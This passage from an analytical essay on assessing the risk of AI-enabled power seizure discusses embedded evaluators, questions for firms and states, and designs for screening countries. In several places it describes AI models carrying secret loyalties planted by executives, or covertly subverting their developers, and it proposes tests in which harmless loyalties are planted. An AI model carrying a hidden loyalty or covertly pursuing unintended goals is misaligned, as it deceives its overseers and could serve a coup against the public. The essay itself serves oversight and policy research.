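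Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR will publish its own findings, and Anthropic can't block publication. Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. If a customer were a government, METR might discover a worrying use of a model and be unable to describe it because of the exception for customer data.

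Six researchers may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says that all three violated its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right,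 employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

It is unclear whether any of these evaluators will look for a secret loyalty. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers models that covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of unintended goals, whereas a secret loyalty would be a goal that someone at the developer intended. The same tests might reveal both, since in both cases the model hides something. But an evaluator who starts from management's account of what a model should do is relying on the people most able to plant a secret loyalty.

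Executives also choose the evaluators and can presumably end a voluntary arrangement. Illinois SB 315, whose audits are due to begin in 2028, would make outside checks less dependent on executives' goodwill, but its effect on this threat will depend on what the auditors examine. For example, the yearly reviews in Anthropic's 2025 framework covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. An executive could follow every procedure and still plant a loyalty in a model if no procedure addressed it.

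### Questions for a firm, its home state and the link between them

An assessor focused on a few leading states and firms could ask more direct questions. Forethought recommends safeguards for developers and governments, and an assessor could easily turn most of them into checks. Some of the questions below, particularly those about the link between firm and state, go beyond Forethought's list and draw on the disputes over Claude and the Emirati data centres.

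For the firm:

- Do the model's rules forbid it to help with a coup, even if the request comes from the firm's own leaders?
- Who can order a change to a model's training, and who else would see the order?
- Have independent teams searched the models, the training data and the training code for secret loyalties?
- Who can use unreleased models or versions without safeguards, and would the security measures stop a senior executive?
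- Who outside the firm knows what its best models can do and how it is using its compute?
- Who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive?

For the home state:

- Does the legislature have its own experts who can inspect a frontier developer, or does only the executive branch have them?
- Does the law forbid officials to use government AI for partisan ends?
- Can any one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup?
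- If the government merged the leading AI projects, who would supervise the result?

For the link between them:

- What uses do the government's contracts rule out, and who could detect a breach?
- Which emergency powers would let the government compel the firm, block its releases or take it over, and how soon could a court intervene?
- Does any critical government system depend on this firm alone?
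- Who can alter or shut off each copy of a model that the government uses?
- Do officials have financial ties to the firm or its owners?

A safeguard that is easy to remove offers little protection, so the assessor should also ask who could undo each one and how long it would take. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader might dismantle many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but thinks no one person could remove certain others, such as government oversight or terms of service that the developer enforces technically.

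The questions also suit democracies best. Forethought limits its analysis of safeguards to democracies, although it thinks many of the principles apply elsewhere. An assessor of China would learn little by asking whether the legislature can restrain the leadership, and might learn more by asking whether the army, the security services and the civilian ministries buy AI from different suppliers. A faction that controlled a shared supplier could use it against the others.

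The table below shows what one entry might look like, using Anthropic and the United States at the end of November 2026. It gives brief answers to ten of the questions and is not a full assessment. The last column is a rough judgment of how much an outsider can find out.

| Question | Answer | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the model's rules forbid helping with a coup? | Yes. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude tells it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic | Yes |
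| Who can order a change to a model's training? | The 2025 framework says who approves relevant training runs, but not who can change what a model values | Partly |
| Have outsiders searched for secret loyalties? | METR has the access to try, and its reports should show whether it has | Partly |
| Who can use unreleased models? | Anthropic answered survey questions about internal use, but any exemptions for its leaders are unclear | Partly |
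| Can the state inspect the developer? | The White House accord is voluntary. California can fine the firm for violating its own framework | Yes |
| Can one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup? | Unknown, because the details of military systems are mostly secret | No |
| What do the contracts rule out? | Anthropic's terms barred two uses, but it could not see the Pentagon's prompts | Yes, through a lawsuit |
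| Which emergency powers apply? | Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act and used export controls | Partly |
| Does the Pentagon depend on this firm alone? | No, OpenAI supplies it too, but which systems rely on which firm is unclear | Partly |
| Who can shut off the government's copies? | The Pentagon can, and Anthropic cannot | Yes, through a lawsuit |

Four of the ten answers are public, two of them only because Anthropic sued. An entry for another Pentagon supplier would have more gaps. The only entirely secret answer is the most important one for Forethought's simplest threat model, in which a head of state gives orders to an army of obedient machines. A government could let a legislative committee see that answer without publishing it.

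The row on emergency powers also shows how fast a government can act. NDTV reports that by 12 June 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and that it lifted the ban on 30 June. The Future of Life Institute describes an order to suspend Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, within days of its public release. Officials cited national security. The same power could stop a developer from supplying AI to plotters abroad, or from helping a foreign government that a president wanted to weaken. Because the power is helpful in the first case and harmful in the second, the assessor would need to know who can invoke it and who reviews its use.

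### Weaknesses of studying only a few

An assessment of a few leading states and firms covers too few cases for statistical analysis. If nine firms went three years without an attempted seizure, that would be weak evidence of safety. Even if each firm had a 5% risk of an attempt each year, there would be about a 25% chance of seeing none (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). Researchers also could not use such a record to work out which safeguards matter, whereas coup forecasters can do this with decades of data on more than 150 countries.

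Assessors can partly get around this by testing safeguards instead of waiting for seizures. For example, a developer could plant harmless secret loyalties in 20 test models and see how many its auditors find. The result would be approximate, since auditors who miss one loyalty in ten would find all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A determined executive might also hide a loyalty better than a research team would. But the test would provide direct evidence about one safeguard, which no country ranking does.

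Reliance on what firms disclose is harder to overcome. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. That may be good enough for grading ordinary safety practices, but not for detecting a plot, because an executive planning one has every reason to give reassuring answers to the survey. A focused assessment would need evidence that the executive doesn't control, such as a cloud company's records of compute use, court documents, or interviews with employees who can speak without fear of dismissal. If a firm refuses to answer, the assessor should record the refusal instead of guessing at a grade.

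Publishing the answers could also help plotters. If an entry named the only three people who must approve a change to a model, a conspirator would know whom to bribe or threaten. Anthropic gives a similar reason for using embedded evaluators. It can't publish everything relevant to safety because malicious actors could use some of it, so the evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. An assessor of power seizure risk could do the same, but readers would have to trust the assessor.

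The entries would soon be out of date. In February 2026, a couple of months after Stelling and colleagues published their paper, Anthropic replaced the framework they had scored. The list of firms changes too. When the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable. The institute kept it in the index for one more edition, and DeepSeek released a new model after the cut-off date. Updating an entry whenever a firm changes its board, merges or signs a military contract would help more than updating on a fixed schedule.

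Existing lists also differ because their publishers choose companies for different reasons. For its index, the Future of Life Institute chooses highly capable companies, including at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. SaferAI's paper, by Stelling and colleagues, covers the companies that had published the frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Only five of the 16 companies on the two lists appear on both. The index omits Amazon and Microsoft, although they own much of the hardware that other developers use. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not in the paper because they had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

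The most serious objection to a focused assessment is that it neglects people in countries that only buy or copy AI. Colonels in a small country could use a rented model to overthrow their government while assessors were studying only the leading states and firms.

An explicit rule for inclusion would answer part of this objection. The assessment might include a firm if its best model, released or not, was within six months of the frontier, or if any government or army got more than half of its AI services from that firm. It would also include the firm's home state. These thresholds are arbitrary, but six months would include the best open-weight developers, which were about four months behind the frontier in mid-2026. The second condition would add firms such as a cloud operator that has no model of its own but runs the systems of several armies.

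The rule would keep the list fairly short. If 50 countries depended on the same four suppliers, it would add only four companies to the assessment. But an assessor using the rule would miss an army that ran an open-weight model on its own machines, because the army would have no identifiable supplier. The assessor would find it only by looking at the country itself.

### Screening first, then tracing the chains

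Another design combines the two approaches. Assessors would first screen all countries quickly, then study in detail the chains of control that seem most dangerous. The screening would record different dangers in separate columns, which might cover the army's role in politics and any recent coups; how well the courts and legislature restrain the executive; how the government and army use AI; and their main AI suppliers. A country would go on to the second stage if any column looked bad enough, so a good score for courts couldn't offset an army that obeys only the president. Leading developers and their home states would always go on to the second stage, because early signs of a secret loyalty might appear in a firm before they appeared in national statistics.

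In the second stage, the assessor would trace the chain for each dangerous use of AI, asking the questions above about the supplier, its home state and the buyer. The colonels' country would be included because of its history of coups, and the assessor would then examine the foreign company that could close the colonels' account. An army with its own copy of an open-weight model would also be included, but there the assessor would focus on who commands the machines and who could cut off spare parts.

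The screening would make mistakes. Suppose 10 of 160 countries have a dangerous chain, and the screening catches eight of them but also flags 24 harmless countries. If the assessors had time for only 12 close studies and chose at random among the 32 flagged countries, they would find three of the ten dangerous chains on average. Grouping countries by supplier would help. If the 32 countries relied on eight suppliers, the assessors could study every supplier and still have time for four of the countries. The two dangerous countries that the screening missed would still get no close study, but a focused assessment of American and Chinese firms would probably have missed those countries' domestic weaknesses too.

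Newspapers might also turn the screening into a ranking, which would draw attention mainly to the countries at the top. The assessors could reduce this risk by publishing the columns without a total and listing flagged countries alphabetically, with the reason for each flag.

The table compares the three designs on the five tests for a unit of analysis. Its entries are judgments based on how each design works, because nobody has yet applied the last two designs to AI-enabled power seizure.

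| Test | Cross-national ranking | Focused assessment | Screening, then close study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers those who could act | Presidents and generals, but company executives only indirectly | Leaders of the chosen states and firms, but not plotters elsewhere | Both groups, apart from countries the screening misses |
| Covers those who would suffer | Well for seizures at home, poorly for those that spread from abroad | Poorly, unless the entry rule takes account of dependence | Fairly well, because it records which countries share a supplier |
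| Tells cases apart | Poorly where countries rent the same models | Well, but with few cases to compare | Roughly in the screening, well in the close studies |
| Researchers can measure it | Well, mostly from existing statistics | Poorly without inside access or court records | Well for institutions, poorly for suppliers and chains |
| Points to someone able to respond | The country's own government | A particular firm, official, regulator or court | The same, and it tells buyers which supplier to question |

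The two-stage design does better than a ranking on most tests, but it has the same measurement problem as a focused assessment. It also needs the names of each government's AI suppliers, which neither of the other designs strictly requires. Commercial records are incomplete, and armies often keep their purchases secret. But governments know their own suppliers, so a group of democracies could compare lists privately and find out which companies they all depend on, without waiting for a researcher to assemble the data or for a developer to give outsiders access.
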